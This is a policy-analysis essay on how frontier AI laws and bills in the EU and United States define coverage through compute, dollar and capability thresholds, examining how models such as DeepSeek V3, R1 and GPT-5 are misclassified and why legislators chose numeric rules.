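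On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which sets its computing threshold in dollars rather than operations. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company also earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. At 2024 prices, $100 million bought roughly 10^26 operations. If prices halved, it would buy twice as many, so the threshold in operations would rise without any official deciding to raise it.

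This test could cover a company that has trained no model itself, such as a business that earned $500 million from a product built on another firm's model. That makes sense for a bill about the power to shut systems down. A developer that only published its model for download might not qualify, because nobody would be using a service it ran. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, considering the technology's capabilities and the burden on small businesses, among other factors. The numbers would therefore be provisional, as the figure in Executive Order 14110 was meant to be, though the Secretary could raise or lower them.

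The executive branch chose a capability test instead. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through classified benchmarking. The lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warn that developers may have limited visibility into this process. A secret threshold gives companies almost no legal certainty, but participation is voluntary, so a company that misjudges whether its model is covered does not break the law.

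### The 10^25 proposal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends covering only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year. Because the budget alone can meet the financial condition, this test would cover the laboratory with high spending and little revenue that the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. Anthropic adds that the computing needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

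By October, a draft bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress. On October 17, Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

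Sacks' figure matches the framework's compute condition, but the strength of his conclusion depends on whether the draft also includes the framework's revenue and research test. The draft is private. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as putting the framework's ideas into a bill, but attributes the test to the framework without separately stating that the draft contains it. If the draft dropped the test, Sacks would have a strong case, because a run of 10^25 operations cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices and many startups could afford one. If the draft kept it, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no obligations, whatever it trained.

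Sacks's word "eventually" deserves some weight even then. As training gets cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer companies, and coverage will depend almost entirely on the money condition. "AI-derived" revenue can also grow without the company growing. A software firm with $600 million in sales might have earned almost none of it from AI in 2024, but might have to count most of it as AI-derived once every product contains a model. If that firm also trained a model above 10^25 operations, it would be a covered developer. The objection is therefore more plausible for established software companies than for the startups Sacks was defending.

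The argument for a lower compute threshold is that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10^25 operations would match a run of 10^26 from about three years and four months earlier. On that assumption, a law passed in 2027 with a threshold of 10^25 would cover models about as capable as those the drafters of Executive Order 14110 had in mind in 2023. Both sides also have interests at stake. A lower compute threshold would extend the law to competitors who train more cheaply than Anthropic does, and Sacks invests in startups.

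### One developer, every test

Suppose a company spends about $30 million training a general-purpose model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations. It offers the model in Europe and the United States, earns $200 million a year from AI, and has spent $250 million a year on AI development for three years. The European test covers the model, but none of the numeric American tests do. The last column shows what happens if the company then spends $120 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and its finances otherwise stay the same. Most of the answers change, but the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's framework still exclude the company because of its revenue and spending.

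| Coverage test | 3 × 10^25 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | Must report |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | No | All duties |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | No | Lighter duties |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | No | All duties |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | No | Lower tier |
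| FRONTIER Act | No | Lowest of three tiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, fails on price and revenue | No, fails on revenue |
| Anthropic's framework | No, fails on revenue and spending | No, fails on revenue and spending |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Depends on classified tests | Depends on classified tests |

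## Models the numbers misclassify

Every compute threshold in these laws is based on the assumptions that models trained with more computing are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of danger, so the second assumption is hard to test. The first is easier to test because developers publish benchmark results and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates how much computing was used to train many models.

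### A third of the European threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and a successor, R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek published V3's size and how much data it was trained on, so anyone can apply the first section's formula. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI found no evidence for some people's suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

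R1 is V3 with additional reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the main stage of this training used about 6 × 10^23 operations. DeepSeek did not report how many questions it used in each training step, so the true figure could be half that, and a later stage may have used as many operations as the main one. On these assumptions, R1's total is between 3.6 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

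Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, one of the more precise figures in Epoch AI's list. According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, DeepSeek's V3 substantially outperforms it, although V3's training took less than a tenth as many GPU hours. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, which was ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks where DeepSeek reported both scores. The table uses Llama 3.1 405B's performance as the line between high and low capability in January 2025.

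| | More capable than Llama 3.1 405B | No more capable than Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | o1 (no figure; Epoch AI infers it from o1's performance and OpenAI's resources) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25); the original GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25, low precision) |
| Below 10^25 | V3 (3.3 × 10^24); R1 (3.6 to 4.5 × 10^24) | Llama 3 70B (about 6 × 10^24) |

The threshold classifies o1 and Llama 3 70B correctly, but it misses V3 and R1 and includes two models that V3 had overtaken. The EU's duties did not begin until August 2025, so the table tests the threshold, not the Commission's enforcement. R1 might have met the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but under the Commission's later guidelines DeepSeek would not have had to report it.

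V3 and R1 were below the threshold from the start, whereas GPT-4 was among the best models when OpenAI released it and became over-included only as others improved. A law can deal with this kind of over-inclusion by letting old models leave the class. Under the AI Act, a provider can ask for a reassessment if the Commission designated its model. If the model was classified because it crossed 10^25 operations, the provider can only contest the classification when it notifies the Commission.

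### GPT-5 and the American threshold

A similar table for 10^26 operations would be mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computing than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, where new reasoning methods let a developer cut the computing in the main run roughly tenfold without losing performance.

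In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match GPT-4.5's performance by spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training or, with the new methods, $20 million and $2 million. At the 2024 price of about $10 million for 10^25 operations, the first budget buys 2 × 10^26 operations and the second 2.2 × 10^25. The two models would perform equally well but fall on opposite sides of the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, while the EU would presume that both had high-impact capabilities. The tenfold saving is a rough figure and varies with the benchmark.

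OpenAI has not published the totals for either model, and outside estimates of GPT-4.5 disagree about whether it exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25, inferred from benchmark scores. To estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI separately assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and real runs often achieve 20% to 60% of that. Multiplying the low values gives 6 × 10^25 operations, and the high values give almost 9 × 10^26. Most of that range is above the American threshold, but the benchmark estimate is below it.

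If the benchmark estimate is right, GPT-5 was also below 10^26, and SB 53's definition would have excluded a model that Epoch AI called state of the art. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold. But it would not have to publish a report on a model like GPT-5, because SB 53 requires those reports only for frontier models. A company with no model above the threshold, such as DeepSeek, would have no duties under the law.

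The episode also undermined a late-2024 suggestion from Transformer to set the threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount then expected for GPT-5. Transformer had reasoned that the leading language models consistently used the most compute. Epoch AI later found that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of those models were below 6.3 × 10^25, and therefore below 10^26. Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

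Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more computing than GPT-4.5, which would make the more capable model the larger one again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but Epoch AI's list has no estimate for it.

### Counting models that outsiders cannot measure

Epoch AI's list contains 33 models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The list dates from mid-2025 and includes neither GPT-5 nor any model released in 2026. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight entries have no figure because Epoch AI could only infer from the model's performance and its developer's resources that the model had probably crossed the threshold.

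When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested the method on models whose true totals it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a range of 1.1 to 5. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. An error of that size matters little for a model at 10^27, but many models are near one of the thresholds.

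Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds start from incomplete data. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run and then sampled smaller ones from the historical distribution. Lawyers discussing the state laws have quoted Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

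| Date | Forecast | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | Not given | 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Start of 2028 | Epoch AI | Not given | 80 |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

Epoch AI expects about 80 models above 10^26 almost a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. The forecasts broadly agree, but this is weaker confirmation because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Neither forecast counts every model that companies modify, and Kumar and Manning note that some models above that threshold will never reach the European or American market.

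Most of the additional models will not be at the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but as with a Californian threshold tied to the frontier, models would drop out without becoming safer. Companies would also need to know the size of their rivals' training runs, which is mostly secret.

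### Why the same number means less each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. At the threefold yearly gain from the SB 1047 example, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 takes 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026. At a sixfold gain, it takes 2.8 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold.

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by enough to change the answer. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast reports existing estimates of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year.

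| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in 2026 to match 10^26 in 2024 | Years until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (lowest estimate) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 5.3 times (highest estimate) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls at the lowest estimated rate, a model as good as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would stay above the European threshold until late 2027 or 2028. At the highest estimated rate, it could have fallen below the threshold by early 2026. SB 1047's equivalent-performance clause was meant to account for this decline, but developers would have had to choose a rate from this wide range.

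Some of the savings in computation come from a model's design. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. If it had activated all of them for each token, the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes other designs with similar effects, including Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

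Developers have also moved computing from training to use. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps to answer each question, so a smaller model can give better answers if its operator uses more computing per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less in training, within limits. None of the numeric thresholds in the previous sections counts computing in use. Including it would be awkward, because the same model may use little computing per answer for one customer and much more for another, and nobody knows the total before release.

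Companies have commercial reasons for this shift. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that answering users took 44% of OpenAI's computing. It also reports that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, which the company also needed for experiments and customers.

A third cause of drift is distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, and they estimate that distillation could reduce the computing needed by up to tenfold. The European rules on counting leave out the larger model's training, and New York dropped its clause on distillation. A developer can also distill another company's model. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain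 and Wu, 2026), Anthropic has said that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude.

A company can save on computing by following others, even if it doesn't distil their models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of research computing budgets at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a company that already knows which methods work can skip some of them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this inconclusive because they have data on only three companies. A coverage test based on the final run leaves out most of the leader's spending, so it understates the gap in effort between the leader and the follower.

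### Hooker's critique and the case for a filter

In 2024, before V3 existed, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that many improvements in performance are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". V3 and GPT-5 illustrate her objection better than the examples she had at the time.

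Defenders of the thresholds accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) break the link between computing and risk into three steps. More computing reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to improve the model's capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to increase the harm it could do. Each connection is imperfect, so they call the amount of computing "a very crude proxy for risk". The last connection is especially weak, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

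But they think Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter, which compute suits because it is easy to measure and known early. They also propose matching the strength of a duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude proxy would trigger notification and testing, while a better measure, such as demonstrated capabilities, would decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its own risks, whatever they are.

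This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about over-inclusion. If the law covers Llama 3.1 405B by mistake, Meta has to evaluate an ordinary model, which is a tolerable burden. The argument is a much weaker answer to the complaint about under-inclusion, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler point to other laws for dangerous small models. Those laws help with biased hiring tools but not much with a general-purpose model that can help someone attack a computer network.

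The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance, which Pistillo also worked on, adds another defence. New capabilities can appear suddenly as models get larger. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability emerged at about 2 × 10^22 operations. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, watching those models gives regulators a warning and society time to prepare before smaller models catch up.

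The length of the warning matters most, and recent evidence suggests that it is short. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. Reasoning methods emerged around September 2024, and R1 followed about four months later. California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's thresholds once a year and the legislature then has to act, so the warning period would usually end before the law changed.

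Heim and Koessler also expected the link between computing and risk to weaken gradually. The reasoning methods arrived within weeks of their paper's last revision in August 2024 and weakened its case for laws that count only pre-training. Heim and Koessler had recommended this partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and, with one exception, no more than 14%. R1's main stage of reinforcement learning added about 18% to V3's total, and a second stage of the same size would double that. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all decided to count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

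### Avoidance, and repairs to the count

A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Heim and Koessler consider this difficult, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. Pistillo and Villalobos use a relationship from earlier scaling research, in which loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. By that relationship, a developer that uses half its planned compute ends up with about 11% higher loss.

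| Planned run | Increase in loss from stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 1.14 × 10^26 | 2% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 11% |
| 10^27 | 41% |

A developer that would only just have crossed the line therefore gives up little by staying below it, while one far above it would give up a great deal. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% change in loss as about the smallest that is statistically distinguishable. A numeric threshold will always miss some of the models closest to it, just as a speed limit misses a driver who slows from 68 to 64, but the harm is limited because those models are barely weaker than the ones just above.

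Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry more about how the threshold affects model design. Developers might stop training at the line and leave their models more error-prone than necessary, or they might prefer designs that use less computing for reasons unrelated to safety. Either would be hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-saving. Computing is expensive, and DeepSeek designed V3 before the European duties applied to anyone, so we can infer little about a developer's motives from its model being below the line.

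Pistillo and Villalobos look for gaps in the legal texts. They identify four ways to raise a model's capabilities that the American order, the AI Act or both might leave out of the count: extensive fine-tuning, training a new model with the help of an older one, enlarging an existing model instead of starting again, and using more computing per answer. Their repairs would add something to the official total in each case:

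| Gap | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training |
| Learning from an existing model | Adjust for savings of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging an existing model | Adjust for savings of 20% to 76% |
| More computing per answer | Take it into account, using estimates of how much training it replaces |

The 15% figure is the most carefully derived. By the same scaling relationship, a model needs 14.4% more computing to reduce its loss by 2%, and Pistillo and Villalobos round this up. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it usually takes less than 1% of the original computing, and the model repository Hugging Face already held more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. The 15% threshold is less than half of the European Commission's one-third test for deciding when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

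The other repairs reintroduce much of the uncertainty that the number was supposed to remove. Suppose a developer distils a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and a California-style law multiplies the count by "up to" ten to adjust for the computation that distillation saved. If the regulator applies the full factor, the model counts as 1.5 × 10^26 and the law covers it, but if it applies a factor of three, the model counts as 4.5 × 10^25 and the law does not. Somebody would have to decide how much the model had gained from its teacher, and developers' records don't contain that figure. A fixed factor would avoid the argument but overstate the total for most distilled models. In Diver's terms, the repairs improve congruence but reduce transparency.

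### What a capability test would get wrong

A capability test would have covered R1 and exempted the original GPT-4, correcting the clearest errors in the first table, but it would also have made new ones. If the test had required a model to match o1 on most of the 11 benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, R1 would have failed, since it was ahead on only five. Replacing a single benchmark could have reversed the result. The scores also came from DeepSeek itself. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably slightly better overall and warns that laboratories tend to publish results that favor their own models.

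Here DeepSeek wanted its scores to look high. A developer facing extra duties for a high score would want a low one, and Heim and Koessler note that it might lower its result on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. An equivalent cut in computing would weaken the model. A regulator could run its own tests, but it would need access to every model that might qualify.

Benchmarks also become outdated, and they do not exist for every kind of model. Epoch AI found no standard benchmark for video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and had to judge them partly by which videos people preferred. For reasoning models, the score depends on how much computing the tester allows for each answer, so a coverage test would also have to specify that amount. A model tested at a low setting could appear harmless and then perform far better for a customer who paid for more computing.

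These errors would also be less predictable than those of a compute threshold. DeepSeek could have known before training V3 that the model would use a third of 10^25 operations, but nobody could have told it in advance how R1 would compare with o1. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds at length, but they reject a multi-part qualitative test because they think it would leave companies too uncertain and discourage innovation.

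Heim and Koessler suggest that once compute becomes a worse guide, a law could cover models above a compute threshold and also the most capable models below it. The number of users could be a further measure for widely used models. The AI Act comes closest to this, since the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities or reach, whatever its compute. To designate R1, the Commission would have had to notice the model, gather evidence and compare R1 with o1, after DeepSeek had already published it for anyone to download.

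## Why legislators chose numbers

The EU, California, New York, Illinois and most of the bills in Congress put a number in the coverage test, even though frontier AI looks better suited to a standard. Kaplow's analysis favours rules when the same question comes up often and the cases resemble one another. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the models differ, and the technology changes every year. There are at least five possible explanations for the choice of a number, and the legislative records support some much better than others.

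### Six developers or forty

The puzzle comes partly from counting only the companies that a law ends up covering. In a coverage test, every company that has to find out whether the law applies to it counts as a case, including the many that will learn it does not. With the first section's invented figures, a rule costs $4 million more to write than a standard and breaks even after about 11 cases. If only six developers had to check, the rule would cost $5.24 million in total and the standard $3.4 million.

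Companies outside the law can close that $1.84 million gap. The number of companies needed depends on how unsure a description would leave them about whether the law covers them. Suppose comparing a training run with a numeric threshold takes $1,000 of staff time, and none of these companies goes to court.

| What a company outside the law pays for advice under a description | What it saves under a number | Companies needed before the number is cheaper |
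|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (full advice) | $199,000 | 10 |
| $20,000 (a short letter) | $19,000 | 97 |
| $1,000 (the answer is obvious) | Nothing | No number is enough |

In August 2026 the European Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about missing summaries of their training data, so at least that many provide general-purpose models in Europe. If 30 companies not covered by the law each paid for full legal advice, a numeric threshold would save about $4.1 million overall. If each needed only a short letter, a description such as "the most advanced models" would be cheaper by nearly $1.3 million. Most companies that train models are too far behind the leaders to worry that such a phrase covers them. It mainly creates doubt for the few companies that are a year or so behind.

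Even the larger saving, $4.1 million, is small compared with the harm these laws address. California treats damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. If using a number instead of a description raised the chance of one such event by a little over 0.4 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel the saving. Lower legal costs therefore justify a number only if the description would have missed the same dangerous models, which could happen if officials had no time to apply it.

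Legislators considered how hard it would be to determine whom a law covers. SB 53's July 2025 version told the Attorney General to aim for "simpler determinations" when redefining which developers were covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But how often a law applies does not predict whether it uses a number. New York City's hiring law used a description although it affected a great many employers (Wright and colleagues listed 511 just to draw their sample), while supercomputer export controls used a number and drew 459 licence applications in one year.

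### What a developer knows before training

Timing is the reason given most often in the records. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, but it has to test a finished model to learn what the model can do. The EU's recitals give this reason, and President Biden's order needed a test that worked for companies still planning to train a large model. The July version of SB 53 also asked the Attorney General to consider whether a developer could tell that it was covered "before beginning to train or deploy" a model.

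The argument is strong for laws whose duties start before training, as they would have under SB 1047. It is weaker for SB 53. In the July text, the number only picked out the company. Once a developer had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, it had to publish a report on every new foundation model it released, whatever the model's size. By the time a report was due, the developer could have finished testing the model. Its safety protocol also had to explain how, if at all, the developer excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. Each company therefore used a description rather than a number to decide which of its models needed the full protocol.

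The enacted law requires these reports only for models that were themselves trained with more than 10^26 operations. It may exempt GPT-5, which the July text would have covered if any OpenAI model had crossed the threshold. A capability test would have come early enough, so timing does not explain the change.

Developers know the number of parameters and the size of the training data in advance, just as they know compute. Timing therefore explains why legislators measured something that goes into a model, but not why they chose compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that many people consider compute the best of the three measures because it tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate.

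Timing correctly predicts the form of most of the other rules. New York employers already have their hiring software, so a description raised no timing problem. Executive Order 14409 relies on benchmarks, which require a model to test, and participation is voluntary. The supercomputer controls are the exception. Exporters had a finished machine that officials could have tested, but Commerce still used a number calculated from the machine's specifications.

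### Agencies, courts and the word "small"

Someone has to apply a descriptive standard, and the US Supreme Court has made that harder for federal agencies. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended this practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

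*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which the department defined in 2010 as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today, unless a court found that the statute implicitly authorized the department to define the term, it would compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better. "Frontier model" is at least as open to argument as "small", and much more money may depend on it. If Congress writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into the statute, nobody can sue over how advanced a frontier model has to be, though people can still argue about which operations count.

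Two older doctrines limit Congress's delegation of power to agencies. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it can decide matters of great economic or political significance. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its power to legislate. In practice, Congress can easily satisfy it by supplying an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. The Court kept this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), a case about subsidies for phone and internet service, though some commentators had expected a stricter one.

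The major questions doctrine could also make it hard for an agency to move beyond a numeric threshold. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical statute that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security set the technical conditions for a licensing scheme, as Executive Order 14110 did for reporting. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test when a new kind of system reaches the frontier with little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly authorized this expansion. The agency could more safely adjust its existing threshold than replace it with a better measure.

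Ordinary procedure also slows agencies down. They normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and answer them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

But these doctrines did not constrain the people who wrote most of the thresholds. The Biden order came eight months before *Loper Bright*. The doctrines limit what Congress can delegate to federal agencies, so they did not bind legislators in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels. California's legislators were even willing to delegate for a while, in SB 1047 and then in the July version of SB 53.

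The doctrines fit the bills in Congress better, but they explain only part of the design. They give a careful drafter reason to grant the agency explicit power to change the threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does. But they don't explain why the agency may only raise it, since Congress could authorize reductions in the same sentence.

The simpler version of this explanation is that legislators had no regulator able to judge models. SB 53 supports it, since the bill dropped SB 1047's proposed Board of Frontier Models and left enforcement to the Attorney General. The EU also supports it, because it has a specialized AI Office and a scientific panel, and it is the only jurisdiction here whose binding frontier law lets officials bring a model under the law because of what it can do. New York City is a counterexample, because the council used a description instead of a number and left enforcement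 to a department that was not equipped for it. A weak regulator is therefore a good reason to use a number, but legislators do not always act on it.

### Start-ups and haggling

A numeric threshold lets legislators make a promise that the people affected can check. A start-up could hardly tell from SB 1047's performance clause whether the bill covered it, but every founder understands a $100 million cost threshold. Legislators made a similar promise with SB 53's revenue threshold.

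Numbers are also easy to bargain over, because the parties can change them a little at a time. SB 53's revenue threshold rose fivefold between July and September 2025. The casualty threshold in its definition of a catastrophe fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in the July version to more than 50 in the final one.

Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, offer a theory of who gains from this kind of bargaining. In their model, many firms each run one risky activity. Each unit of care a firm takes produces one unit of benefit, shared equally among all the firms, but the firm alone pays for it. The regulator does not know the costs, listens to whoever lobbies, and takes what they say at face value. Lobbying costs money, including a fixed cost to begin.

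Suppose a unit of care costs one firm $0.40 and brings $1 in benefits, split evenly among 100 firms including that one. More care would be better overall, but the firm gets back only one cent per unit, so it loses 39 cents and lobbies for less. The other firms would also gain only a cent each, which is too little to cover the cost of lobbying, so they stay silent. The regulator hears only from the firm that wants less care and relaxes the rule.

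If the regulator has to set a single rule for all 100 activities, an extra unit of care everywhere still costs the same firm $0.40, but the firm now receives a cent from each activity, or $1 in total. It therefore lobbies for more care, which is also what society wants. Mahoney and Sanchirico conclude that a specific rule tends to favour the party with the largest stake, while a general rule avoids that bias but may fit individual activities badly.

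Frontier AI laws are specific in this sense because they apply to a few companies in one industry. The model therefore predicts that the thresholds will drift towards what the interested companies want. The money thresholds did rise, but the increases mostly helped companies below the leaders. Anthropic, which would be covered anyway, has proposed a lower compute threshold than any state has adopted. Its proposal is closer to the model's general rule, where a firm accepts a burden because its competitors will bear it too. The model also doesn't explain the choice between numbers and descriptions, since a narrow standard would attract the same lobbying.

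Legislators almost never bargained over the compute figure. Once 10^26 was in the text of SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's act, they kept it, while they removed some of the dollar figures around it and added more. Legislators can bargain over words too. Colorado replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence" after industry pressure and a lawsuit, but a start-up there still can't tell how much it gained, as it could with a numeric threshold. The wish to reassure start-ups is a good explanation for the dollar thresholds, but it does little to explain the compute threshold.

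### Borrowed numbers

Biden's order and SB 1047 used the 10^26 figure to single out models that nobody had yet seen. *Legal Considerations* explains that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model trained with 10^26 would be a significant step into unknown territory. The figure remained in use even after developers began to train models above it and this reason no longer applied.

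The committee's July analysis of SB 53 shows that little work was going into the figure by then. The staff wrote that the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU's act and the report of Newsom's expert group, and that 10^26 was ten times the European threshold and matched one in SB 1047. They did not explain why it was the right level. The analysis even gives the threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, a speed ten million times that of the 10,000 chips in the first section. The bill itself used the correct unit, and a slip by busy staff is only weak evidence of inattention to the figure.

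The staff kept the threshold despite evidence in their own analysis that it was too high to cover some frontier models and might soon be unremarkable for others. The analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of modern frontier models, but R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a twentieth of the bill's threshold. The analysis also quotes a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as models did in 2023. If GPT-4 is the starting point, that is about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 20 times the threshold.

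An Arizona bill, HB 4098, goes further and copies a test that New York has abandoned. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that the bill has the same compute, cost and distillation criteria as New York's act. New York's legislature passed those criteria in June 2025 and has since replaced them. Eric Posner's account of legislatures as imitators fits this group of laws well.

Copying also largely explains why legislators would write a rule for so few developers. A copied rule takes almost no work to write, so it can take less work overall than a standard even if it applies to only six developers. But this comparison leaves out the work of checking whether the number is any good.

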